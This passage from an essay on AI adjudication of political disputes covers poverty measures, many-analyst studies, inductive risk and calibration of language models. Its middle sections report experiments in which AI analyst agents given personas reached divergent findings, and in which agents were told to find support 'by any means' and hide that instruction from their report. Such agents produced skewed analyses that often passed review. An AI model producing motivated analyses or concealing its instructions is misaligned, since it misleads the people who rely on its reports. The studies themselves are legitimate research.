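| Fixed at 15 | 1 in 5 (20%) | None (0%) |
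| Fixed at 27 | 2 in 5 (40%) | 2 in 5 (40%) |
| 60% of the median income | 1 in 5 (20%) | 2 in 5 (40%) |

Poverty disappeared when measured against a fixed poverty line of 15 and didn't change against a fixed line of 27. It doubled against a line set at 60% of the median, which is the income of the person in the middle. The median rose from 30 to 60, which raised that line from 18 to 36, so the person whose income grew from 20 to 26 was now counted as poor.

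The choice between these lines depends on what is bad about being poor, not on any further fact about the five incomes. If the problem is going without food or heating, a fixed line makes sense, although someone still has to decide how much food and heating is enough. If the problem is being unable to live as most people around you do, the line should rise with the median.

Britain had a real dispute of this kind when incomes fell. The Child Poverty Act of 2010 set several targets for 2020, and the best known used a poverty line at 60% of median income. In the year to spring 2011, after the financial crisis, the median fell, so the line fell too. The number of children below it dropped by about 300,000, while the number below a fixed line barely changed. Iain Duncan Smith, the minister responsible, argued that a measure was perverse if poverty could fall because people on middle incomes had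 become poorer. Campaigners replied that children suffer when their families fall far behind everyone else, and that one odd year didn't discredit the measure. In 2016 Parliament abolished the targets and required ministers to report on children in workless households and on school results instead. Critics objected that most poor children had a working parent, and that worklessness is at most a cause of poverty. The House of Lords resisted the change, and the government agreed to keep publishing the income figures.

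Both sides in that dispute could read the same tables, so Nagel's "if" works up to a point. An AI could report that child poverty fell by one measure and hardly moved by another, and both statements would be true regardless of anyone's values. Choosing a measure also doesn't determine the result. A minister who prefers the relative line still has to accept the number it produces, even when it is embarrassing.

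But the AI's answer would then be a list of conditional findings, and the parties asked for a ruling on poverty. Someone has to choose which measures to list, because any income could serve as a fixed line, and a law with a poverty target needs a single measure. The AI could avoid this problem when the plausible measures agree, so how often it can give a plain answer to a mixed claim depends on how often they do. If the poorest person's income had gone from 10 to 20 and nothing else had changed, poverty would have fallen to zero under both the fixed line of 15 and the relative one, and it would be pedantic to refuse to say so.

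### Human teams with the same data

Even after everyone has agreed on a measure, careful investigators can reach different results, contrary to what a defender of the second premise might expect. Social scientists have tested this by giving many teams the same data and question. In an early study, 29 teams looked at whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't.

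The largest test on a political subject is *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022). Breznau, Rinke and colleagues recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Every team received the same international survey data, in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016, along with figures on immigration. All the researchers became co-authors whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to publish.

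The 71 teams produced 1,253 statistical models, no two identical. About 25% of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, and 17% were positive and significant. The rest were not distinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for different measures of immigration, so there were 89 in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

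Breznau and his co-authors then tried to explain the spread. They recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include, and added measures of the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs. Together, these factors left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Neither expertise nor belief was significantly related to what a team found.

The teams' results differed less than their conclusions suggest. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) pointed out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that 90% of the estimates lay within 0.037 standard deviations of zero, far less than what researchers usually call a small effect. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, so teams that nearly agreed on its size could report opposite conclusions.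 The organisers accepted in their reply (Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke, 2023) that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. An AI asked whether immigration undermines the welfare state could reasonably have answered from these results that any effect in the data looks very small.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses under one name. The survey asked about six areas of policy, and immigration could mean the share of residents born abroad or the number arriving each year. Results differed within teams as well as between them. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce the conditions in which social scientists normally work, where a hypothesis is given and the data seem suitable. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but Engzell's point also supports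 the second premise, because part of the apparent disagreement about method came from not specifying what the question meant.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, similarly found that the results varied only within a narrow range when they reanalysed the red-card data with a precise definition of the effect they wanted to estimate.

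### Whether the researchers' politics mattered

Before the immigration study began, its organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the answers to sort the 71 teams into 31 that favoured immigration, nine that opposed it and the moderates in between. On average, the pro-immigration teams estimated that immigration had a slightly positive effect on support for social programmes (0.014), and the anti-immigration teams a slightly negative one (−0.019). Adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience widened the gap to 0.085, roughly the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the adjusted estimates.

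Five decisions together accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. They included whether to combine the survey questions into one score, whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow, and whether to include every country. Borjas and Breznau think this also explains why the 2022 analysis found no effect of belief. That analysis held the teams' methods constant, which would remove any effect ideology has through the choice of methods.

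Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, dispute the finding. They say that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the link with ideology is no longer significant once the error is corrected. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the four teams dropped out because of how the original analysis classified their disciplines. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error false and see no reason to change their conclusions.

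Two pairs of competent researchers examined the same data about bias in research, and each produced a wide set of analyses that mostly supported its own position. Borjas and Breznau estimated 883 models and, using a lenient threshold, found a significant effect of ideology in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models and found no significant effect in 81. The other three were the original analysis and two close variants. The data include only nine anti-immigration teams, which may be too few to decide between the two positions. It is safer to conclude that choices of method can change a result than that political views drove those choices.

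### AI analysts with opposed beliefs

Human researchers can't be assigned beliefs at random, and they rarely record the analyses they try and discard. AI agents have neither limitation. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposed personas, each a short paragraph that paraphrased a real position in the scientific debate. They ran 20 agents with each persona, 160 in all.

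The agents were copies of the same Anthropic model, with the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. None was instructed to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

Opposed personas led the agents to different findings on all four questions. On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap that Miao and colleagues calculated for the human teams in the earlier study. Miao and colleagues sorted those teams by whether they believed the hypothesis, not by their views on immigration law. The data on the human teams are disputed, which makes the human figure an unreliable benchmark, but the gap between the agents doesn't depend on it.

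The reports didn't look biased. A different company's AI model reviewed a summary of each and passed 137 of the 160 (86%) as free of major errors. The gaps above come only from reports that passed. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses without knowing that an AI had produced them. In 31 cases (78%), at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. The reviewers often disagreed about which analyses were flawed, so a pass isn't strong proof of quality. However, the two personas' analyses passed at similar rates.

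As a control, the experimenters shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real link with public opinion. The opposed personas still produced different findings, with a gap of 0.008. At least some of the difference must therefore have come from the analysis.

The agents' logs show that the two groups got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap widened as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when the agents picked their final model. For instance, two agents with opposite personas ran simple models and saw similar small negative effects of immigration. The anti-immigration agent called this a consistent result, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and added controls. Both responses are ordinary practice. The pro-immigration agents were also more likely to measure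 immigration by arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and less likely to use the share of foreign-born residents, which tended to give negative ones.

Miao and colleagues tested whether agreeing on that last choice, what to measure, would close the gap. They told every agent to estimate the effect of the foreign-born share on a single combined score for welfare support. A similar gap remained, as it did when they replaced the Anthropic model with one from OpenAI. A precise question had narrowed the spread in the red-card data, but here opposed agents still analyzed the data in different ways.

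### How unusual a finding is

An agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Anyone who wants a respectable analysis in favour of a conclusion can now afford to keep running agents until one produces it, and a reader who sees only the final report can't tell that this happened. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic called the m-value, short for "multiverse value", to expose this practice.

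The familiar p-value takes the method as given. It tells you how often fresh data would produce a result at least as extreme as the reported one if there were no real effect. The m-value takes the data as given and compares the reported result with those that other defensible methods would have produced:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

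Suppose a think tank reports that a minimum wage increase cut teenage employment by 5%. An AI runs 200 defensible analyses of the same data, and only four of them show a fall of 5% or more. That is 2% of the analyses, which is doubled to give an m-value of 0.04. The think tank's method may be sound, but few other defensible methods would have shown such a large fall. If the reported fall had been near the middle of the 200 results, the m-value would have been close to 1.

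Miao and colleagues built a comparison set for the immigration question from the models their agents had tried along the way, including those of a neutral persona. After review, 4,392 models remained. About 71% gave a negative estimate, and the middle 95% ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Measured in effect sizes, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average margin of error reported for a single analysis. For this question, the choice of method therefore created more uncertainty than the limited sample did.

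They then compared 897 estimates from the human teams with this set. If the human estimates had been typical of the set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant estimates. One anti-immigration team's result would almost never have arisen by chance under the team's own method, but its m-value was 0.03.

Miao and colleagues read the excess as a sign of selective reporting. But it could also have arisen because about a fifth of the human estimates came from types of model that the agents never tried. The m-value depends on which analyses are in the comparison set, and therefore on the AI models and prompts that generated them. A low m-value doesn't make a finding wrong, because most analysts may share a bad habit that the unusual study avoided.

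### When a stated belief makes little difference

Another experiment, reported in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), found a much weaker effect of belief. The researchers had four language models run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets: the red cards, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. They fixed in advance the quantity the models would estimate. Some prompts described the hypothesis as probably false and others as probably true. A third kind asked for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis, and the most extreme version told the agent to do this by any means and not to mention the instruction in its report.

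Instructions to look for support for the hypothesis changed the results a great deal, while describing it as true or false changed them only modestly. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher under the most extreme prompt than under the sceptical one on the election surveys, and 66 points higher on the programming trial. An AI auditor with access to the full record of each run rejected more than half of the analyses done under instructions to look for support, compared with just over a fifth of the others. Excluding the rejected analyses reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

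Differences between the two experiments could explain the contrast. Miao and colleagues reminded their agents of their perspective at the start of every round, told them to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, and made them choose one model out of 100. Bertran and colleagues stated the belief once and let the agent work. Repeated reminders and a long search may lead an agent to treat a belief more like an instruction. People use AI for research in both ways, so neither result is obviously more realistic. But a user who mentions an opinion in passing probably has less influence than one who keeps asking the AI to try again.

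Bertran and colleagues also gave their agents the written method of one human team from the red-card study. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, even though they had to fill in details the description left out. For that analysis, at least, the published method was detailed enough for the agents to reach nearly the same answer each time.

### Beliefs, values and the spread of results

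None of these experiments shows directly that a value judgement changed a finding. The personas in the coffee and gut-bacteria experiments held beliefs about facts, and someone can believe that coffee is harmful without having unusual values. The immigration personas combined factual beliefs with a wish for tougher or more relaxed laws, and nobody tested the two separately. A defender of the second premise can call all of this bias that a better investigator would avoid, and argue that a truthful AI would have no persona and no preferred result.

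That reply addresses the gap between the personas, but not the range of results an agent without a persona could reach. Such an agent still has to choose between stocks and flows, or decide which countries to compare. Some of these choices have right answers, and a better AI would know more of them. Where the evidence doesn't favour one choice, the agent may follow the most common practice in its training data. This can favour one side of a dispute as much as a value judgement would, even if it isn't one, and the losing side could reasonably ask why that practice should decide the matter.

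The AI could address this by reporting the whole spread of results instead of a single number. Miao and colleagues and Bertran and colleagues recommend something like this, and it would make a convenient outlier much easier to spot. It works best when the spread is narrow. If 90% of defensible analyses put the effect of a wage increase on jobs close to zero, neither Ana nor Ben can easily dismiss that result.

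A full report helps less when the results vary widely. According to Borjas and Breznau, published estimates of how a minimum wage increase affects employment run from strongly negative to strongly positive, so Ana and Ben might each find a respectable analysis to quote. The most common result isn't necessarily the most probable one. The share of models that gave a negative estimate on immigration, 71%, reflects how often the agents tried each method, and nobody has shown that the popular methods are more accurate. An average of human researchers' findings could lean one way too, since fewer than one in ten researchers in the immigration study wanted stricter laws, as Borjas and Breznau note in City Journal.

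Someone also has to decide which analyses are good enough to include, and every analysis in the set may share a disputed measure. A thousand careful estimates of how the minimum wage affects relative poverty wouldn't persuade someone who thinks poverty can only be measured against a fixed line. Ana and Ben would do better to agree on a measure, and on a rule for choosing among methods, before the AI runs any analyses. Neither would yet know which choice favoured them, so they would have less reason to insist on a convenient one. If they still couldn't agree, the AI could give each of them an accurate answer, but to separate questions.

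## How much evidence is enough to assert something

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on how to measure employment and analyse the data, and the AI then estimates a 70% probability that a higher minimum wage would reduce employment. Ben wants the AI to say plainly that it would. Ana thinks 70% is too low for that. More research might change the probability, but someone would still have to decide how high it must be before the AI asserts the claim. If that decision depends on values, the second premise of the separation argument is doubtful even if Ana and Ben accept every number.

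Philosophers discuss this problem as a challenge to the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a claim. The ideal lets values influence which questions scientists study and what people do with the answers. Dressel's *Inductive risk* gives two reasons for wanting it. Scientists whose values shaped their findings would be making decisions for citizens who never agreed to those values, and they might believe things because they wanted them to be true. The first worry would be greater with an AI whose rulings a whole country had to accept.

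### Rudner's argument

People who doubt that science can be value-free often point out that scientists choose their topics and have biases. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought these arguments weak. Scientists choose a topic before the research starts, and a better scientist would be less biased. He offered an argument that applies even to a perfect scientist:

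1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, in their work as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We would want to be much surer that the drug was safe than that the buckles were sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. He also wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had been that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was enough.

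Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. An AI with no political preferences would face this risk too, because its evidence would also be incomplete. A defender of the second premise therefore can't dismiss inductive risk as a bias that a better investigator would avoid.

### A threshold from two costs

A little algebra makes Rudner's fourth step precise. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of asserting it if it is false, and M the cost of staying silent if it is true. Asserting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. It is better to assert the claim when

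(1 − p)F < pM, which is the same as p > F/(F + M).

Ben cares most about workers who would lose their jobs because nobody had warned the legislature, so he thinks silence about a real loss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Ana fears that a false alarm would deny millions of people a pay rise, so she thinks a false alarm is nine times as bad as silence about a real loss. The table shows what Ben, Ana and someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would each want the AI to do at a probability of 0.7.

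| | F | M | Threshold | Expected cost of asserting | Expected cost of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | Assert |
| Equal costs | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Assert |
| Ana | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 | Stay silent |

Ana and Ben agree about all the evidence, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so they don't need a common unit for measuring harm. Dressel derives the same formula for a more general version that also counts the benefits of being right. There, F is how much better it is to avoid an error than to make it, and M is how much better it is to state a truth than to miss it.

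The result is stranger if the AI has to answer yes or no. F then measures how bad a wrong "yes" would be and M how bad a wrong "no" would be, and Ana's weights would make the AI answer "no" even though "yes" is more than twice as likely to be true. A truthful AI couldn't do this, because a flat "no" with a 70% chance of being false would surely be a negligent falsehood. For the same reason, it couldn't flatly assert a claim with a probability of 0.3, though Ben's weights would lead it to. The ban on negligent falsehoods therefore limits how far such weights can move an AI's answer. But someone has to set the ban's own threshold, because it covers statements that are "unacceptably" likely to be false.

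Scientists also apply different thresholds to the same evidence. *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus, 2021) describes how the doctor Barry Marshall concluded in the early 1980s that a bacterium caused stomach ulcers, while most of his colleagues still blamed excess acid. Marshall's research funding was running out, so he had more to gain from being right than they did. He swallowed a vial of the bacteria and became ill, and later research confirmed the link.

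Once the evidence was strong enough, it no longer mattered that Marshall and his colleagues had different thresholds. A claim with a probability of 0.99 passes every threshold in the table. This gives defenders of AI adjudication some hope, because an AI that learned more from the same data would leave fewer questions in the range where Ana and Ben disagree about what to assert.

### Borderline tumours

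Rudner looked for value judgements at the end of an investigation, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists also risk error earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her main example is research on dioxins, a family of toxic industrial by-products.

In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats that had eaten dioxin. Regulators relied on it heavily, so other pathologists later re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once for the paper industry. They looked at the same tissue but counted different numbers of rats with tumours, as Douglas reports:

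| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kg of body weight) | Dow Chemical, 1978 | For the EPA, 1980 | For the paper industry, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading couldn't agree on every slide, so they voted, and four votes out of seven counted as a consensus. Calling every borderline growth a tumour will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is and may burden industry with the costs of unnecessary regulation, while calling them all harmless will make it look safer and may harm public health. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its rules.

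Researchers often prevent bias by hiding which animals received the chemical. That couldn't fully work here because the two higher doses caused other liver damage that was visible on the slides. The pathologists therefore knew which slides came from heavily dosed rats, and which way a mistake would push the result. Douglas concludes that they had to consider how bad each kind of mistake would be.

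The table doesn't show that anyone's values changed the counts. Pathologists had revised their categories for liver growths in the 1980s, which could explain much of the drop in 1990. All three readings also showed a statistically significant increase in tumours at the two higher doses, though they differed on its size. But Douglas's claim is about what scientists ought to do when they can foresee the consequences of a borderline call. For that claim, it is enough that the calls were hard and regulators used the results.

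Scientists then had to decide whether there was a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. With only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected one extra cancer per 100 rats at the lowest dose. Some scientists inferred that there was a safe dose, and others that low doses carried a small risk the study had missed. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that didn't, such as the United States. A larger study would have reduced the risk of a mistake in either direction, but even one with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

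Douglas thinks scientists can ignore values where there is almost no chance of error, or where an error would affect nobody outside the field. She also accepts that wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it, so scientists may use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as part of that evidence.

An AI studying the minimum wage would make many borderline calls of its own. For example, it might have to decide from incomplete payroll records whether a restaurant had cut a job or just failed to report it. The 70% figure Ana and Ben saw would already depend on thousands of such decisions.

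### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. If a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of active virus, a doctor might think the probability too low to inject children, while a vet thinks it high enough to inject pet monkeys. A scientist who declares the batch either safe or unsafe will therefore fail one of them. But if the scientist gives both of them the probability, each can decide according to how bad a mistake would be.

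Jeffrey's reply suits the separation argument well. The AI would say "70%" without judging whose fear was more important. Ben would then treat the claim as established, but Ana would not. Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching a probability to each. More recently, Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* has defended Jeffrey's reply by drawing on theories of rational belief.

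Rudner had anticipated the reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and so must have decided that the evidence for that number was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He seems right that someone can be 70% confident of rain without accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence.

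But an adviser has to tell other people something. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, tries to repair Rudner's argument by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, likewise place the issue in reporting a probability rather than having one. If an AI's estimate could reasonably have been anything from 65% to 75%, publishing "70%" is a choice that could turn out badly. Still, the AI can publish the range as well, and an error of a few points will usually do much less harm than a wrong "yes" or "no". The regress shows that no report can be completely free of risk, but the risk may become too small to matter.

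### Hedges and verbal scales

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can systematically avoid these value judgements by making uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully. Its example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. An AI could do the same by replacing "the increase would cost jobs" with "the increase would change employment by between −3% and +1%".

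If that range still leaves too much doubt, the AI can widen it. A range from −15% to +10% would almost certainly be correct, but it wouldn't help a legislator decide how to vote. Widening the range lowers the risk of error but raises the risk of leaving people without guidance they could have had, so the AI must again weigh F against M. An AI has an advantage over a printed report because it can give several ranges with a probability for each and answer questions about them. That would help a patient user, but a news alert or a ballot guide has room for only one sentence.

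Public bodies often express probabilities in words. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" means one between 33% and 66%. An AI whose estimate ran from 60% to 72% could defend either phrase, though a newspaper would treat them very differently. Which one it should choose depends on whether overstating or understating the risk would be worse. Rudner assumed that scientists must report their results by accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Steele generalises this assumption to other forms of reporting, and verbal scales show why that helps Rudner's argument. A scale with seven steps still has boundaries, so a scientist whose estimate straddles one faces the same kind of choice as a scientist deciding whether to accept or reject.

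Douglas has a different objection to leaving whoever uses the science to weigh the consequences of error. A regulator who receives only a final probability can't reconsider the borderline slides that went into it, and may not know that there were any. The regulator can't reconsider earlier decisions about what to study either. Harvard and Winsberg repeat an example in which scientists in 1925 think it improbable that smoking causes cancer, and society has to decide whether to pay for research. The research will probably change that probability, but nobody can predict in which direction. An AI's probability for job losses will similarly depend on which studies someone thought worth funding.

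### Whose values set the threshold

An evidence threshold need not come from moral or political values. Dressel tests Rudner's argument on an imaginary ideal scientist who assigns probabilities and chooses the option with the highest expected value. This scientist considers consequences for science, such as a promising new line of research, separately from consequences for everyone else, such as worse public health. The scientific consequences get a weight T between 0 and 1, and the others get 1 − T. If T is 1, the scientist can still calculate a threshold from the scientific consequences alone. Dressel concludes that inductive risk doesn't force anyone to use moral values, although he thinks the ideal scientist sometimes should.

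Someone might object that setting T at 1 is itself a moral judgement, because it treats the other consequences as unimportant. Dressel answers that ignoring a harm is different from approving of it. A funding agency may rightly ignore what a rejection does to an applicant's career, but it may not set out to damage that career.

This works better for a physicist than for an AI that rules on political disputes. Scientists usually want strong evidence before they announce an effect, so an AI that followed their practice would probably decline to assert a claim with a probability of 0.7. That would please Ana if the claim was that the increase eliminates jobs, and Ben if the claim was that it reduces poverty. The AI would have no political motive in either case, but the standard would still help whoever wanted people to believe there was no effect.

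A system's threshold can express values even if, as its developers might say, the system has none. Magnus explains why. A technician in a hospital laboratory may run a blood test without knowing how often it misses a disease or raises a false alarm. The balance between those errors may reflect the values of the people who designed the test or the institution that approved it, though it doesn't reflect the technician's. Likewise, a student who calls a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05 is applying a compromise that other people made long ago.

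Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" for cases in which a practice still reflects old values after people have forgotten the reasons for it. The practice can then expose people to risks they would reject if they knew about them. He also discusses software whose workings are secret. If engineers cut corners to meet a deadline, the resulting pattern of errors may not reflect anybody's considered values.

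An AI's threshold could have all of these origins. Its training text contains scientific conventions, and its developer rewards some answers and penalises others. Together these may produce a level of caution that nobody chose. Magnus concludes that handling inductive risk is a social and political problem as well as an ethical one. The useful question for Ana and Ben is therefore who was entitled to choose the threshold, whether or not the AI has values.

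### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a way to make the threshold explicit. They argue that language models guess when uncertain partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". They would instead tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated target, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" would still score zero.

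If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Suppose a model gains one point for a correct answer, gets zero for abstaining, and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence target. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, its expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the target. The penalty is one point for a target of 0.5, three for 0.75, and nine for 0.9.

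This is the earlier threshold with M set to 1 and F set to t/(1 − t). A model trained with a target of 0.9 would treat a false statement as nine times as bad as a missed truth, as Ana does. Ben's weights correspond to a target of 0.2 and a penalty of a quarter of a point. Developers can use the formula to train a model to respect a threshold, but it works equally well with other thresholds.

In the proposal, whoever writes the test sets t and states it in the instructions. For a chatbot in public use, the developer could choose one value of t for everyone. This would be simple and easy to audit, but it would impose one company's view of how serious errors are on millions of people with different problems, just as a single verdict on the vaccine would not suit both the doctor and the vet.

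Users could choose their own targets instead. The AI would then tell Ben that the increase would cause job losses and tell Ana that it didn't know. It wouldn't lie to either of them, and each would get an answer suited to the mistake they feared most. But they asked the AI to settle their dispute, and giving them different answers wouldn't do that.

Stephen John (2015) treats inductive risk as a question of what scientists owe the people they are addressing. He says the argument from inductive risk doesn't apply to public communication, where moral and political values should play no part. A chatbot blurs the line between private and public communication, since each conversation is private but the same system has millions of them. A standard of evidence that suits one user's decision about a medicine may not suit a ruling that a whole country will rely on.

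The law shows how a society can set such thresholds openly. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, which in effect treats the two errors as equally bad. Judges apply these standards without choosing new ones for each case. Ana and Ben, or a legislature acting for both, could set a threshold before the AI looked at the evidence, so that its ruling would depend on their value judgement rather than its own.

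### Whether models' words match their confidence

A confidence target works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is right. Hedges such as "probably" help readers only if they reflect how confident the model is. Two experiments from 2026 tested how well models use such words.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities for events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights. The models had to describe each event's likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same numbers. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for putting the phrases in the right order, and no other model scored above 0.78. Its choices also closely matched the probability ranges that experts assign to the phrases.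 On average, all nine models overstated how likely the events were, though GPT-5.4 did so only very slightly.

The models also had to say how certain each prediction was. Certainty is separate from probability, because a probability of 70% could come from one small survey or from dozens of good studies. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on this task, and no model scored above 0.40. The models nearly always chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain".

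That result may be too harsh. Even the least certain predictions in the test had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so a sensible person might also have avoided calling any of them "completely uncertain", but the scoring penalised models for leaving phrases unused. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the experimenters measured uncertainty by the variance of the predictions, which was still far below its score for likelihood.

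Those models were describing numbers that someone had given them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether models' hedges reflect their own confidence. They had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets, then sampled more answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original. They treated a model as confident in a statement if its other answers rarely contradicted it. They didn't require models to use hedges as people do. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a reader could learn to interpret it.

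The models weren't very consistent in how they used hedges. Liu and Cohan calculated a model's average confidence when it used each hedge in one set of questions, then used that average to predict its confidence when it used the same hedge in other questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. A reader who had learned how confident GPT-5 was when it said "I think" in one subject could be badly misled in another.

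Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. However, its confidence was much the same whichever hedge it used, so a reader could learn little from the hedges about how sure it was. Most models' expressions seemed to fall in a similar order of confidence across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged statements. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged statements, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B, a large open model, fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

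This method measures whether a model gives consistent answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as fully confident, so even perfectly consistent hedges wouldn't show that its claims were likely to be true. Developers have also released stronger models since these experiments. The results suggest that the best models of early 2026 could choose a suitable word for a known probability, but that readers couldn't reliably infer a model's confidence from its hedges. Ana and Ben would do better to ask for a number and check how often claims given that number are true.

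### How far a well-calibrated AI would escape

An AI is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% are true. Developers can train for this without choosing a confidence target. Suppose that a model reports probability r and pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the claim is true and r² if it is false. If the model's real confidence is p, its expected penalty is

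p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which is smallest when r equals p. The model therefore does best by reporting its real confidence, whatever anyone thinks about the costs of error. If an AI like this gave Ana and Ben a figure of 70% for a precisely worded claim, neither could complain that it had set the bar for assertion in the other's favour. Jeffrey's reply works much better for such a machine than for the scientists of 1956, who rarely had a number to give.

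A well-calibrated probability is not necessarily the best one available. Two AIs could both be well calibrated and still give 60% and 80% for the same claim, because they have different evidence or use it differently. Calibration is also hard to check on disputed questions. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without the wage increase. An AI could establish a record on similar questions with clear answers, such as next year's employment figures, but people would have to judge whether that record was a good guide to its accuracy on the disputed ones.

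A well-calibrated AI would still face the earlier choices, such as how to classify incomplete payroll records, and would still be limited by gaps in the research. As with choices of method, it could report how the results vary with these classifications. But if the probability varied widely, somebody would have to decide which borderline classifications to trust, and the consequences of being wrong would again be relevant.

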